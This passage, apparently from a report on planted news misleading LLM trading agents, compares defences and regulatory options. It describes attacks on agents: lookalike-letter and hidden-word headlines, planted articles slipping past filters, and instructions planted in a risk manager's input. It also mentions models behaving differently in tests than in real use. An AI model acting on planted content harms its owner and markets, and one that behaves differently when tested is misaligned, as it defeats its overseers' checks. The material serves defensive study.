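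Pauses in single shares can cause trouble too. On 24 August 2015, US exchanges paused trading almost 1,300 times in about 470 shares and funds. Many of the 470 were exchange-traded funds, which hold a basket of shares. Traders usually keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying one and selling the other, but they couldn't do this reliably while trading kept stopping. Some funds fell much further than the shares they owned.

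The US market-wide halts have a better record. They took effect on four days in March 2020, at the start of the COVID-19 pandemic, each time after a 7% fall. The exchanges concluded in a review that the halts had calmed the market without causing harm. They were judging their own system, but the market did not fall to the 13% threshold during trading on any of the four days. The five-second pause in 2010 also came just before prices recovered.

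AI agents could make the magnet effect stronger or weaker. An agent that takes the halt thresholds into account could sell before prices reach them, and many agents on the same model might do so at the same moment. But if its owner has set it to check the news again before trading resumes, an agent could also use the pause to look for a denial, which a frightened investor might not do. Otherwise, it may send the same order as soon as the market reopens.

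## Protecting a trading agent from planted news

An operator can reduce the harm from planted news even if the agent can't recognise it. Cleaning software removes lookalike letters, and some teams of agents act on false reports much less often than a single agent does, but a plainly written lie can get past both. The stronger protections are outside the language model. The operator can require a check for an independent source and limit how much money the agent can commit before that check succeeds. These protections also delay or shrink trades on true news.

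### Cleaning the text

The easiest measure to apply deals with headlines that look normal to a person but not to a program. Rizvani and colleagues wrote a small program that finds Cyrillic letters in a headline and replaces them with the Latin letters they imitate. It undid every lookalike-letter attack in their experiments and took less than a tenth of a second per headline.

They did not test a cleaning program on hidden words, and they doubt that any program could remove every kind of disguise. For example, some punctuation marks resemble letters, but a program that replaced them all would garble genuine headlines that use them as separators.

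An operator can't assume that somebody else has cleaned the text. Of four popular tools for extracting text from web pages, only one removed hidden words, and none converted lookalike letters by default. Three trading platforms also passed on web text with little cleaning. Rizvani and colleagues warned the platforms in September 2025, so some may have changed since.

Switching to a model that resists altered text is a more expensive defence than cleaning the text. Lookalike letters affected o3 much less than FinBERT, but with unaltered headlines the trading system earned 2.4 percentage points less over the 14 months with o3. The letters changed the final return by about four points less with o3, so even if every change was a loss, switching to o3 would raise the expected return only if the chance of an attack were above about 60%. The cleaning program protects FinBERT against the same letters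 at almost no cost.

### Why filters on wording fail

Wang and Saxena argue that no filter can reliably detect forgeries from their text alone, because a forger can copy the exact wording of a genuine announcement, such as a regulator's rejection of a drug. Many real forgeries are clumsier, so a filter may catch some of them. But the features that made false items persuasive in Wang and Saxena's tests, a named source and urgent wording, are also common in genuine breaking news. Filters designed for prompt injection do not help, because they look for instructions and a false report contains none.

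A filter should be evaluated on both its residual attack success rate, which is the share of attacks that still change the agent's decision when the filter is on, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of true items it blocks. A filter that blocked everything would stop every attack but be useless, so Wang and Saxena recommend comparing filters at the same false-positive rate.

A filter for planted news can do harm even if its false-positive rate is low. If an agent reads 1,000 items a day and one is planted, a filter with a 5% false-positive rate blocks about 50 true stories and stops at most one planted item. If the filter reacts to urgent wording, the true stories it blocks may include the most valuable news of the day.

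In *The Corroboration Illusion*, Lu and Zhang (2026) tested a filter at that 5% rate with AI forecasters, which read news and estimate the probability of future events. They planted five false articles for each question. The filter blocked text that a language model scored as too predictable, a common sign of machine writing. At first it removed every planted article, but most got through after the researchers slightly changed how they generated them. Of the forecasts the articles could have changed, they then pushed 67% across the 50% line, compared with 74% when there was no filter.

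Selecting articles more strictly by relevance made the problem slightly worse. One forecaster kept up to ten articles per question, and about four were false. A more cautious version kept at most five, but nearly four were still false because the planted articles matched the question better than real news did. The attack changed 77% of the cautious version's forecasts. These forecasters used small open models, so the percentages may not apply to a trading agent that uses a better model.

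### Teams of agents

Many trading systems split the work among several agents, which might catch one another's mistakes. Wang and Saxena compared three such teams with a single agent, using five false news items on eight stocks. Each design ended with the same trading instructions and was run 200 times with false news.

| Design | How it works | Decisions changed | Decisions changed, against the design's own baseline |
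|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | One model reads everything and trades | 75% | 75% |
| Debate | Three analysts exchange views for two rounds, then a trader reads the whole discussion | 74% | 84% |
| Chain | A news analyst reports to a risk evaluator, who reports to a trader | 28% | 31% |
| Aggregator | Three analysts work separately, and an aggregator combines their reports for a trader | 9% | 10% |

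The third column compares every design with the single agent's decision on real news. The last column compares each team with its own decision on real news, which is the fairer comparison.

Debate failed because the analysts had all read the same false story. Each then saw the others discussing it, and the trader saw three analysts agree. Their agreement added almost no evidence. Under the formula for groups of similar agents, three analysts whose judgements have a correlation of 0.9 provide about as much evidence as 1.07 independent analysts.

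The aggregator's analysts read the same news, but they assessed it separately, in terms of company finances, price indicators and market sentiment. The aggregator weighed the false claim against the other reports and gave the trader a cautious summary. In every run, the claim still appeared in at least one agent's output, but the trader usually didn't act on it.

This design may be less effective than the 9% suggests. Wang and Saxena report a false-positive rate near zero, but they measured it on ordinary news, which led the team to trade in only one of the eight stocks. They did not test the design on dramatic news that was true. A team that discounts a false report of an executive's arrest because nothing else supports it might discount a true one for the same reason. The design also needs five model calls for each decision instead of one.

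A larger experiment gave more mixed results. *Poisoning Agentic Alpha* (Na, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested four teams on bitcoin and four technology shares over 61 trading days in early 2026. It replaced a tenth of the news with false stories and counted how often a team switched to the trade the stories favoured.

| Design | GPT-4.1, false bad news | GPT-4.1, false good news | Qwen3, false bad news | Qwen3, false good news |
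|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of three analysts | 1% | 44% | 4% | 43% |
| Analysts revise after reading one another, then average | 2% | 14% | 29% | 85% |
| Chain | 5% | 42% | 23% | 78% |
| Analysts report to one decision agent | 6% | 24% | 17% | 67% |

With GPT-4.1, voting stopped almost all of the false bad news but not the false good news. On 45% of the days when false good news could have changed the decision, at least one of the two unaffected analysts already favoured buying, so one misled analyst was enough to make a majority. Misleading two analysts raised the attack's success rate to 69%.

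Letting analysts revise their reports, which resembles debate, was the best defence against false good news with GPT-4.1 and the worst with Qwen3. Wang and Saxena's result for debate may therefore depend on the model. The Qwen3 figures for good news are less certain because some cover only about 45 cases.

When Na and colleagues combined three kinds of attack meant to make agents buy, every team still resisted better than a single agent. With GPT-4.1, the attacks succeeded 29% to 48% of the time against teams and 70% against a single agent. With Qwen3, they succeeded 60% to 82% of the time against teams and 88% against a single agent. The paper concludes that no architecture is inherently robust, and these results support that conclusion better than they support a general recommendation to add more agents.

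In a separate test, planting instructions in the input of the risk manager, the agent with the final say, succeeded on 95% to 99% of days. Someone who can only publish news could not plant instructions there, but the result is a good reason to enforce the final limit on a trade with ordinary code instead of another language model.

*Adversarial Robustness in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Trading Systems*, a study from the ICLR 2026 conference, also found weaknesses in every role. It covers six technology stocks and uses the same four roles and five kinds of attack as *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*. It may be an earlier version of that work, so it adds little independent support.

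Giving agents opposite tasks seems more promising than asking them to agree. In *Contagion on the Trading Floor* (Sua, Dong and colleagues, 2026), three-quarters of the social-media posts the agents read about Apple were false and negative. Over one month, the posts cost a single agent 5.4 percentage points of return and an ordinary team 4.4 points. A team in which one coordinator looked only for good signs and another only for bad ones lost 1.3 points. With a second model, the ordinary team did worse than the single agent, but the team with opposite tasks again lost only about one point. The experiment covered only Apple shares in November 2021, when their price was rising. In a falling market, the same false posts might have saved the agents money.

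### Checking the source

An agent could refuse to act on a claim until a second source confirms it. Wang and Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs and found none that both recorded where its news came from and required a second source. In their simulated market, 400 agents reacting to one false headline pushed the price down by 9.6%. Requiring a second source reduced the fall to 0.1%, the same as in a market without agents.

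That success follows from the assumption that no second source would repeat the lie. When the check failed for half of the agents, the price fell by at least 5% in 88% of runs. A real check could fail for many agents at once because news outlets repeat each other's reports. The 2025 tariff headline appeared on X, CNBC and Reuters, but Reuters was citing CNBC, so these were not three independent sources.

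Counting articles has the same weakness. Lu and Zhang had a forecaster read each article separately and then take the median estimate. This worked against one planted article. In that case 18% of forecasts changed, not far above the 12% that changed by chance. With five planted articles, 52% changed, because the false articles could outnumber the real ones.

A company's official filings are better evidence than another news story, but they are slow. US companies generally have four business days to report a major event such as a chief executive's departure, so a missing filing doesn't prove that a report is false. Filings can also be fake. In May 2015 someone filed a false takeover offer for the cosmetics company Avon in the SEC's public database, and Avon's shares briefly rose by about 20%. There is also no filing to check for some claims, such as one about what a president is considering.

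A faster check is to verify who issued the news. A company could sign each press release with a secret digital key, and anyone with the matching public key could confirm who signed it and that nobody had altered it. The C2PA standard already attaches similar signed records to pictures and video. Wang and Saxena say the infrastructure to do this for companies' claims does not exist yet. They also point out that a signature proves who made a claim but doesn't prove that the claim is true.

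Digital signatures would have exposed the forged announcements attributed to Emulex, Vinci and Walmart if readers had learned to reject unsigned releases. They would have exposed the false posts from the AP's and the SEC's hacked accounts only if the hackers could not also use the signing keys.

Ordinary code should verify who really published an article before the text reaches the model. The publisher's name made almost no difference to Lu and Zhang's forecaster. A list of 2,000 approved publishers blocked false articles from unknown sites, but not planted articles that carried an approved publisher's name, because the program checked only the name.

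### Limiting the order

A position cap limits the damage when all these checks fail. Suppose an agent with $20,000 to spend reads a false takeover report and would normally buy $16,000 of shares, as in Wang and Saxena's simulation. If the operator caps purchases at 10% of the account per unverified news item, the agent can buy only $2,000 of shares. If the price then drops 18% after a denial, the loss is $360 instead of $2,880.

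The cap protects the owner more than the market. It cuts the total orders from 600 such agents from $9.6 million to $1.2 million, but under the square-root rule, the price move in a medium-sized share falls only from 0.9% to about 0.3%.

The cap should apply to each claim or company, not to each article. Otherwise ten posts repeating the same lie could let the agent trade the whole $20,000. To stop the agent from selling everything after a false report of fraud, the cap also has to cover sales, but the agent would then sell more slowly if the fraud were real.

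The cost of capping purchases based on unverified reports depends on how often those reports are false. Suppose that acting on a true report earns 2% and acting on a false one loses 10%. If 5% of reports are false, the average profit is 1.4%, which is $224 on an uncapped $16,000 purchase but only $28 on one capped at $2,000. The cap therefore lowers the average profit by $196 per report, but cuts the loss on a false report from $1,600 to $200. If 25% of reports are false, trading on them loses 1% on average, and the cap reduces that loss from $160 to $20. These rates are illustrative, and a manipulator can raise the share of false reports about a particular company at any time.

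Wang and Saxena propose requiring stronger evidence for larger trades, but they have not tested the idea. An operator could, for example, let the agent trade up to 10% of the account on an unverified claim, up to 30% after independent confirmation, and up to its normal limit after an official announcement.

Human approval can work alongside the cap. The agent could buy $2,000 immediately and ask its owner about the other $14,000. The request would need to show the order, the claim behind it, the claim's source and the result of any check. Requests should be rare, or owners may learn to dismiss them, which was the weakness of Bloomberg's email warnings in the Vinci case. The approval threshold has to apply to the combined total of related orders, or several small ones could avoid it. Nobody seems to have measured how often owners would catch a false story this way.

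Other limits respond to prices and don't require any judgement about news. In Wang and Saxena's simulated market, an automatic rule froze the agents' orders for ten minutes after an unusually sharp fall, which cut the price drop after the false headline from 9.6% to 1.1%. The rule also caused false alarms. In an hour without any shock, it froze the orders of 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times. With a loss limit and a position cap also in place, their trading fell by more than half. A less sensitive setting reduced the freezes to 1.5 an hour.

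The effect of a loss limit depends on what agents do when they reach it. In the simulation, price falls were smaller when agents stopped trading after a 3% loss. When they sold their shares at that point instead, each wave of sales pushed more agents over the limit, and the price fell by more than half in 400 of 450 runs. The simulated share was thinly traded, so these figures would be too high for a large company. But an operator who relies on stop-loss orders should test what happens if many other agents use the same limit.

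### What brokers must already check

The US market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010, applies to brokers that can send orders directly to an exchange. Their systems must block an order before it reaches the exchange if it would exceed a preset credit or capital limit, or if its price or size suggests a mistake. The broker must generally control these systems itself, and its chief executive must certify them every year. The SEC first enforced the rule in 2013 against Knight Capital, which had lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes because of faulty software.

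In the European Union, the MiFID II directive and its detailed rules on algorithmic trading require investment firms to test their algorithms, set price collars and maximum order sizes, and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. These duties generally do not apply to private customers who run an agent through a broker.

Both sets of rules target malfunctions and excessive risk. A $16,000 order for Apple shares at the current price would pass all of these checks, even if the agent placed it because of a lie. The broker sees the order but not the news behind it, so it can't apply a tighter cap to orders based on unverified claims unless the agent's software labels them. It could use its existing systems to apply one flat limit to all orders from agents.

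A customer who builds an agent from published code probably won't find trading limits built in. Wang and Saxena examined seven code releases, and none enforced a stop-loss or position cap outside the model. None included code to place real orders either, so whoever connects the program to a brokerage account has to add the limits.

### How much waiting costs

The simplest check is to wait and read the news again before trading. An agent that waited ten minutes would have seen the denial of the AP tweet and Bloomberg's correction of the Vinci story, but ten minutes would have been too short for the tariff headline and the Emulex release.

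Waiting does not protect an agent unless it checks the news again before trading. TradingAgents, the most popular published design, took more than four minutes to reach a decision even in its fastest configuration. An agent that slow could have sold because of the AP tweet two minutes after AP journalists had denied it.

Delay costs the most when an agent is meant to trade before prices adjust. The RavenPack study found that prices start to react within seconds, so an agent that waits ten minutes misses nearly all of the early move. But a retail LLM agent would not have traded ahead of the keyword programs anyway. An owner who plans to hold a share for months loses much less by waiting. Before choosing a delay, an operator can estimate its cost by replaying past news and comparing the profit from trading at once with the profit from trading ten minutes later.

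## Detecting planted news and synchronised AI trading: options for regulators

Regulators can usually find out which accounts traded around a false story, but their records don't show whether an AI agent placed an order, which model it used or what it had read. Tagging agents' orders would help identify them fairly cheaply, and logs of agents' inputs could help regulators find out which model an agent used and what it had read. Regulators still can't tell a planted story from a true one using trading data alone, because both can make thousands of agents trade at once.

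### What order records contain

The United States has the most detailed trading records. Regulators did not have enough data to fully analyse the flash crash of 2010, as CAT LLC (2026) recalled in a June letter to the SEC. The SEC responded to the crash by ordering the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), which CAT LLC runs. The CAT follows each order in US shares and options from the moment a broker receives it, through any changes, to its execution or cancellation. A code for each customer lets regulators follow one person's trades across several brokers.

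The Consolidated Audit Trail took in 154 trillion events in 2024, or about 610 billion per trading day. The SEC had expected it to cost about $56 million a year, but the 2025 budget was over $248 million, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). Cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million.

Two of the changes matter for planted news. In January 2026 the SEC let the exchanges remove customers' names and addresses from the CAT, mainly for privacy. A regulator that has a suspicious customer's code must now ask brokers for the name, usually through an older system called blue sheets. Blue sheets include names, addresses and employers, but only for completed trades.

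The operators may also delete CAT data older than three years, according to PolicyRisk. US prosecutors published their complaint over the AP tweet 35 months after the tweet appeared. If an investigation started much later than that, the order records could already be gone.

The CAT doesn't cover futures or cryptocurrencies, so it wouldn't include the E-mini trades of 2013 or the Litecoin purchases of 2021.

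In the UK and the EU, trading venues and firms that execute trades must promptly report orders they suspect are abusive. ESMA's *RTS 6* (2015), a draft of the EU's rules for algorithmic traders, also called for these traders to monitor their own systems for signs of manipulation. A suspicious-order report can include what a broker knows about its customer, which order data can't. But each broker sees only its own customers, and an agent that sells after reading a convincing news story about fraud has done nothing suspicious, so these reports are more likely to catch a person who sold short the day before the story appeared.

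### Tracing who traded before a false story

Suppose somebody publishes a false report of accounting fraud at a US company. The company's shares, which normally have a daily volatility of 3%, fall 4% in three minutes while the rest of the market barely moves.

The investigator first checks whether the fall is abnormal. Typical price moves grow with the square root of time, and the US trading day lasts 390 minutes, so a stock with a typical daily move of 3% has a typical three-minute move of 3% × √(3/390), or about 0.26%. The fall was 15 times as large, which is a good reason to look for news.

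The next step is to find out when the story first appeared. US brokers must keep the clocks for their electronic orders within 50 milliseconds of official time, but a social-media post may show only the minute. The earliest public post also may not be the first version. The owner of the Hammer Capital account said trading desks were already sharing the tariff headline two minutes before his post. The investigator should allow a wide margin of error when estimating the story's start time, and save every early copy before somebody deletes it.

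The investigator can then use the CAT to list customers who, in the days before the story, sold the shares short or bought options that gain value when the price falls. Many will have had ordinary reasons, so the investigator can narrow the list by comparing each position with the customer's usual trading. Someone who normally trades $5,000 a month and suddenly sells $200,000 of shares short would stand out.

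The search also has to cover shares bought while the price is falling, since Mark Jakob made most of his money from Emulex's recovery. It should include other companies in the same industry, because the false United story lowered the share prices of four other airlines.

Finally, the investigator asks the brokers for names and tries to connect one of those people to the story through login, phone or payment records. If the trades came through a foreign bank that holds many clients' shares in a single account, the bank's own regulator may have to help.

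The search fails if the person who planted the story never traded. Wang and Saxena assume the attacker has no capital and no broker, and the hackers behind the AP tweet seem to have had political aims. Investigators can then trace the culprit only through the publication records.

### The agents themselves are hard to see

The same records would show thousands of accounts selling after the story, but not which of them belonged to AI agents. The CAT has a flag, "ALG", for orders with instructions to use a trading algorithm, according to the CAT NMS Plan's *How should Industry Members populate handling instructions for orders received or originated*. The flag concerns how a broker carries out an order, for example by splitting it into small pieces. An order that a pension fund manager decided to place could therefore have the flag, while an AI agent's simple order to sell 100 shares normally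 would not.

British and EU records come closer. *Identification of the relevant parties*, the UK's copy of an EU rule, requires trading venues to record which person or algorithm within a member firm made the investment decision behind an order. Firms must also identify the algorithm in their reports of completed trades, but only if they traded for themselves or had a client's permission to choose the client's investments (FCA's *Identification of person or computer algorithm responsible for the investment decision*). An agent that a retail customer connects to an ordinary brokerage account appears to fall outside this rule.

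Each firm also assigns its own codes to its algorithms. Two banks that built agents on the same language model would report different codes, so a regulator could not tell from the codes that the agents shared a model. In 2025 the EU extended algorithm identification to crypto-asset firms' records, again covering only decisions the firm makes for itself or for clients (Springlex's *Identification of person or computer algorithm within the crypto-asset service provider* (2025)).

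None of these systems records what an algorithm read. They also can't identify investors who follow a chatbot's recommendation but place the order by hand.

### True news also makes agents trade together

If regulators could see agents' orders, treating a sudden burst of identical trades as a sign of manipulation would produce many false alarms. A genuine takeover offer should make many agents buy at once. Agents can also make the same trade at the same time without any dramatic news, as five isolated agents did in Fayaz and colleagues' experiment when they bought TSMC in the same second.

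The text of the story may not help much, because a forger can copy the wording of genuine news.

A regulator can do better by combining several weak signals. The rule for updating the odds that a story is false is

new odds = old odds × (share of planted stories that show the signal / share of true stories that show it).

Suppose 100 planted stories and 100,000 true ones each cause a burst of trading by agents. The table shows how many of each are left after three checks. The percentages are illustrative.

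| Stories left after each check | Planted | True |
|---|---|---|
| Burst of trading by agents | 100 | 100,000 |
| No official confirmation within an hour (90% of planted, 5% of true) | 90 | 5,000 |
| Price has mostly reversed (80%, 10%) | 72 | 500 |
| Somebody profited from an unusual earlier position (50%, 2%) | 36 | 10 |

The odds that a story is planted rise from 1 in 1,000 to almost four to one. The ten true stories may also deserve attention, because well-timed trades before genuine news can be a sign of insider dealing. But the checks miss 64 of the planted stories, including every one whose author didn't trade.

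The calculation is also too optimistic because it treats the signals as independent. An official denial often causes the reversal, so the second check adds less than the table suggests. Since all three checks take time, they are better suited to choosing cases to investigate than to stopping trades.

### Tagging orders from AI agents

A tag would show how much agents trade and how many bought or sold after a given story. If it also recorded which model was used and whether a person approved the trade, a regulator could measure correlations that researchers now have to estimate from experiments.

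India has the closest precedent. In February 2025 its securities regulator, SEBI, issued rules for small investors who trade through algorithms. Brokers must get an exchange's approval for the algorithms they offer, and exchanges issue identifiers that make the algorithms' orders traceable. A provider that keeps its algorithm's logic secret must also register as a research analyst and register the algorithm again when the logic changes. The rules took full effect in April 2026.

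The registration and tagging rules fit LLM agents imperfectly. Investors don't have to register their own programs if these send no more than ten orders a second, and an agent that needs a second or more for each decision won't exceed that limit. Its orders would get a generic tag at most. It is also unclear whether an update to the underlying language model counts as a change in the program's logic.

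The US already tags very large traders. Anyone who trades at least two million shares or $20 million in a day must register with the SEC and give brokers an identification number. In the earlier example, 6,000 agents together bought $96 million of shares, but each bought only $16,000, so a tag for agents would have to depend on how the order originated rather than its size.

Brokers like Robinhood could easily tag AI agents' trades, because connected agents trade in dedicated accounts. Robinhood already gives customers a real-time feed of their agents' activity. Other agents are harder to identify, because some can operate a website or app as a person would, and an investor may not mention that software is using the account. Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions have restricted third-party agents' access to customer accounts. These restrictions could push customers towards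 agents that brokers cannot tag.

The main obstacle in the US would probably be the cost of changing the CAT. When the SEC approved the recent savings, it also capped spending. Changes that would materially raise operating costs now generally need a formal amendment or an SEC order, according to FindKnowDo's *SEC Approves CAT NMS Plan Amendments to Reduce Costs*. Opponents have challenged in court both the CAT's funding and the SEC's authority to require it. Brokers would also have to change their reporting software, and there seems to be no published estimate of what an agent tag would cost.

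Regulators would also have to keep the tags confidential, because other traders who could see agents' orders in real time could trade ahead of them.

### Logs of what agents read

A tag identifies an agent, but connecting its trade to a story requires a log. For each decision, a useful log would contain the text and market data the agent received, the model version, its instructions, its output and the resulting order.

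Investigators could then test whether the false story caused the trade by running the model 100 times on everything it had read and another 100 times without the story. If the agent sold in 80 runs with the story and five without it, the story probably explains the sale. This applies the attack-success test to a real event. The test requires access to the same model, and developers retire old versions, so investigators can't wait years to run it. They also shouldn't rely only on the model's own explanation of its trade, which may leave out what influenced it.

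Storing the logs would be cheap, and most of the cost would be software, security and staff. If 150,000 agents each made ten decisions a day and read 120 kilobytes of text for each, about 20,000 words, the logs would grow by 180 gigabytes a day. Over a year of about 250 trading days, that comes to 45 terabytes, which would cost roughly $12,000 a year to store at common cloud prices.

It is less clear who should keep the logs. The broker sees the order, but the article the agent read may be on the customer's computer or with the company that supplies the model. According to LexBlog's *Agents at the Gate* (2026), Robinhood's disclosures make the customer responsible for monitoring a connected agent. But few customers would keep records that an investigator could use. Brokers would probably object to storing data from software they don't control, customers would probably object to handing over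 their private instructions, and news publishers might object to copies of their articles being stored.

A partial solution is to store a digital fingerprint of each article, a short code that a program calculates from the text. Investigators with a copy of the false story could search for its fingerprint without reading anything else. But changing one letter changes the fingerprint, so the search would miss reworded versions.

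Regulated firms already face record-keeping expectations. In May 2024 ESMA said that firms using AI in services for retail investors should document their data sources, algorithms and decision-making processes, and any later changes. EU rules on algorithmic trading also require firms to record who changed their trading software and when. Neither measure would apply to private customers who build their own agents.

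### Data from AI companies

AI companies could tell regulators how many financial firms and trading agents depend on each model. In October 2025, the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, reported that most authorities were at an early stage of monitoring AI adoption and lacked comparable data. It suggested indicators of dependence on a few suppliers. The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), which represents market regulators, had named supplier concentration and malicious uses of AI as major concerns in a March 2025 consultation report.

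Spreading agents more evenly across models may reduce the average correlation between them only slightly. If three models have 60%, 30% and 10% of the agents, the probability that two randomly chosen agents share a model is 46% (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). With the illustrative correlations used earlier, 0.5 within a model family and 0.3 between families, the average correlation is about 0.39. With five models of equal share, it would be 0.34.

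Market shares matter more for the average reaction, because some models are much easier to fool than others. In the three-model test from *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena's review of agent designs, GPT-5.6 Luna almost never sold after the AP tweet, while DeepSeek V4 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash nearly always did. If 60% of agents used Luna, 30% DeepSeek and 10% Gemini, about 40% of agents would sell. If 60% used DeepSeek, 30% Gemini and 10% Luna, about 88% would. A regulator would therefore need to combine market shares with test results for each model.

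AI companies might also notice the same false headline in thousands of requests, possibly before any exchange saw unusual trading. Searching customers' requests for this purpose would raise serious privacy objections, and a company often can't tell whether a request will lead to a trade. It also wouldn't see requests from agents that run freely available models on their owners' computers.

The UK's regime for critical third parties is a possible legal route, because it gives regulators powers over suppliers that the Treasury designates as critical to the financial system. In June, the FCA's chief executive said that firms must map their dependence on model providers and that the regime was becoming more important than ever (Rathi, 2026, *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI*). AI companies are likely to resist giving out customer numbers, which competitors would like to know.

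### Watching newswires and social media

Monitoring the news itself could give regulators the earliest warning and preserve the evidence. The idea dates back to at least December 2001, when the body that later became FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator, began using a program called SONAR to compare about 10,000 news stories and company filings a day with unusual trading. SONAR produced about 50 to 60 alerts a day for staff to review.

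A language model could match stories to trades more flexibly than a program of that era. Rathi said the FCA was exploring agentic AI as a "first responder" to speed up its monitoring of wholesale markets, using data sets that grow by a billion rows a day. He did not say whether these data sets include social media.

A regulator that notices a suspicious claim can ask the company whether it is true. In the Vinci case, Bloomberg's journalist recognised the forgery about three minutes after the email arrived, so even a fast regulator might have saved only a few minutes. Asking would help more when the company is small and few journalists follow it.

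Regulators still wouldn't see private chats, and access to social-media data can be expensive. People may reasonably object to a government agency reading and judging posts about companies, many of which are honest criticism. A monitor built on a language model could also classify a planted story as true. It should therefore pass doubtful stories to a person, and a regulator shouldn't let it issue public denials.

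### Supervisors' own tests

Before an attack happens, supervisors could give agents invented stories in a closed simulation and measure how many trade, how similar their decisions are and how far the simulated price moves. Project Logos is already studying simulated portfolio managers, though its announced aims do not include planted news.

Such a test could also include a denial several minutes after the false story, a step missing from the published experiments. Some of the stories should be true, because an agent that ignores all dramatic news would otherwise get a perfect score.

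The model calls would cost little. Wang and Saxena paid about $0.0005 for each decision by GPT-4o-mini, so testing 100 agents on 50 stories, with 100 runs each, would take 500,000 decisions and cost about $250. With a model 100 times as expensive, the calls would cost about $25,000. Building a realistic market and persuading firms to submit their agents would be much harder. Firms guard their trading strategies, so a supervisor could let each firm run the test on its own computers and report only the results, but would then have to trust the firm or send somebody to watch.

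The tests would also lose value if developers trained their models on the stories, so supervisors would need to keep the stories secret and replace them regularly. Breeden said in her June 2026 speech that there is evidence of some AI models behaving differently in tests than in real use, so a good result in a simulation may not carry over to the market.

### Reporting incidents and near misses

Incident reports would be most valuable for hoaxes that move no prices. Nobody knows how often agents read planted content and ignore it, or how often an order limit stops the damage. If firms reported these near misses, regulators could estimate the failure rate and learn which protections work.

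Existing incident-reporting systems would probably miss many cases in which planted news misleads an AI agent. Rathi said that 98% of the operational incidents firms reported to the FCA in the previous year concerned technology and cyber issues. An agent that buys shares because of a false headline may have had no technical fault, and its owner may never find out that the story was planted.

International guidance is moving in this direction. On 10 June 2026 the FSB began a consultation on sound practices for adopting AI responsibly. Business Quarter reported in November that the FSB's 12 practices include testing and incident management. The practices apply to individual firms, so by themselves they don't give regulators a shared record of attacks.

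Firms may fear that reporting an incident will lead to a fine or a customer's lawsuit. Aviation regulators reduced a similar fear by accepting confidential reports from pilots. Financial regulators could do the same for near misses, while keeping their power to punish firms that knowingly left an agent unprotected.

### What British and American regulators have done

The Bank of England has mostly studied the problem so far. In April 2025, its Financial Policy Committee set out plans to expand its monitoring of AI (*Financial Stability in Focus*). That October, committee member Jonathan Hall told Parliament that if the Bank spotted a concern, it would normally speak first to the firms involved and then to regulators (Commons, in *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). Bruce reported in April 2026 that the Bank disagreed when Parliament's Treasury Committee accused it of a "wait-and-see"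 approach, and pointed to its scenario analysis and simulations.

In its report of 26 November 2026, the Bank of England said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control AI agents, individually and in groups. It warned that shared technologies and providers were connecting the financial system more closely. Its committee wants safeguards to develop as agents gain authority, according to Business Quarter. The Bank's survey with the FCA gives it regular data on how many firms use agents, but not on the trades those agents make.

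In the US, the SEC proposed rules in July 2023 on conflicts of interest in brokers' and advisers' use of predictive technology, including AI, but withdrew them in June 2025. The rules targeted firms that might use such technology to steer customers toward choices that benefit the firm. They would have done little to help detect outsiders who deceive AI agents.

On 23 June 2026 seven Democratic members of the House of Representatives urged the SEC to return to the issues in that proposal. Foster and Sherman (2026), who led the group, sent the SEC's chairman 13 questions, including whether the agency had assessed the risk of agents acting on manipulated information or rumours, whether similar agents could cause herding, and whether it required safeguards such as transaction logs. They wanted answers by 31 July, but the blog elmerdata.ai had found no public reply by 13 August.

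The SEC could act sooner through its review of the CAT, which began in April 2026. According to Katten's *The CAT's Ninth Life*, the review covers whether to replace blue sheets with a request system that connects customer details to CAT data. That would help regulators find a manipulator's name faster. Since brokers would have to rewrite their software anyway, the SEC could also require them to state whether an AI agent had access to the account.

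## Proving manipulation when the audience is a machine

US, EU and British laws cover most planted news, even when the person who planted it earns almost nothing. A Scottish trader made $97 from false tweets that cut two companies' share prices by 28% and 16%, and the SEC still obtained a judgment against him. The law is much less certain if only software read the falsehood, or if an AI agent wrote it without being told to lie. US judges have thrown out fraud charges in two recent cases about deceiving software that handled cryptocurrency, and no court appears to have ruled on false news aimed at an AI trading agent.

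### What a regulator has to prove

The SEC usually relies on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 and on Rule 10b-5, which it adopted under that section. It has to prove:

- a false or misleading statement, or a scheme to defraud
- materiality, meaning a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider the false fact important
- scienter, an intent to deceive, although most courts also accept extreme recklessness
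- a connection with the purchase or sale of securities.

Other laws differ mainly in the state of mind they require and in whether the speaker must have money at stake.

| Law | State of mind | Must the speaker trade or seek money? |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange Act section 10(b) and Rule 10b-5 | Intent or recklessness | No |
| Exchange Act section 9(a)(4) | Aimed to induce trading, and knew or had reasonable ground to believe the statement was false | Must be buying or selling the security, or be a broker or dealer |
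| Commodity Exchange Act section 6(c)(1) and Rule 180.1 | Intent or recklessness | No |
| Wire fraud | Intent to defraud | Must aim to obtain money or property |
| EU and UK market abuse regulations | Knew or ought to have known that the information was false or misleading | No |

The Commodity Exchange Act covers futures and commodities, and a rule under it copies most of Rule 10b-5. The CFTC can also charge price manipulation, but must then prove that the defendant intended to create an artificial price and succeeded. Only prosecutors can charge wire fraud, which covers false representations sent electronically across state or national borders.

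The EU and UK regulations forbid spreading information that gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals about a price, if the person spreading it knew or ought to have known that it was false or misleading. The French regulator used the "ought to have known" test to fine Bloomberg over the Vinci hoax. It is also a crime in Britain to knowingly or recklessly make misleading statements to induce trades.

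A US regulator suing in a civil court must show that its case is more likely true than not, while a prosecutor must prove guilt beyond a reasonable doubt. If the evidence makes it 70% likely that a defendant knew a story was false, a civil jury should find against the defendant and a criminal jury should acquit. Juries can decide civil cases quickly. In September 2025 a New York jury took less than four hours to find Steven Gallagher, who had promoted shares on Twitter, liable for fraud and manipulative trading (Securities Docket, 2025).

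Private investors who sue under Rule 10b-5 must also prove that they relied on the false statement and lost money because of it. The SEC does not have to prove either, so when the audience is a machine, it need not find a person who read the story and believed it. Investors in a heavily traded share can often use a legal presumption that they relied on the market price, but this is harder for investors in a thinly traded share.

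### Three hoaxes that earned very little

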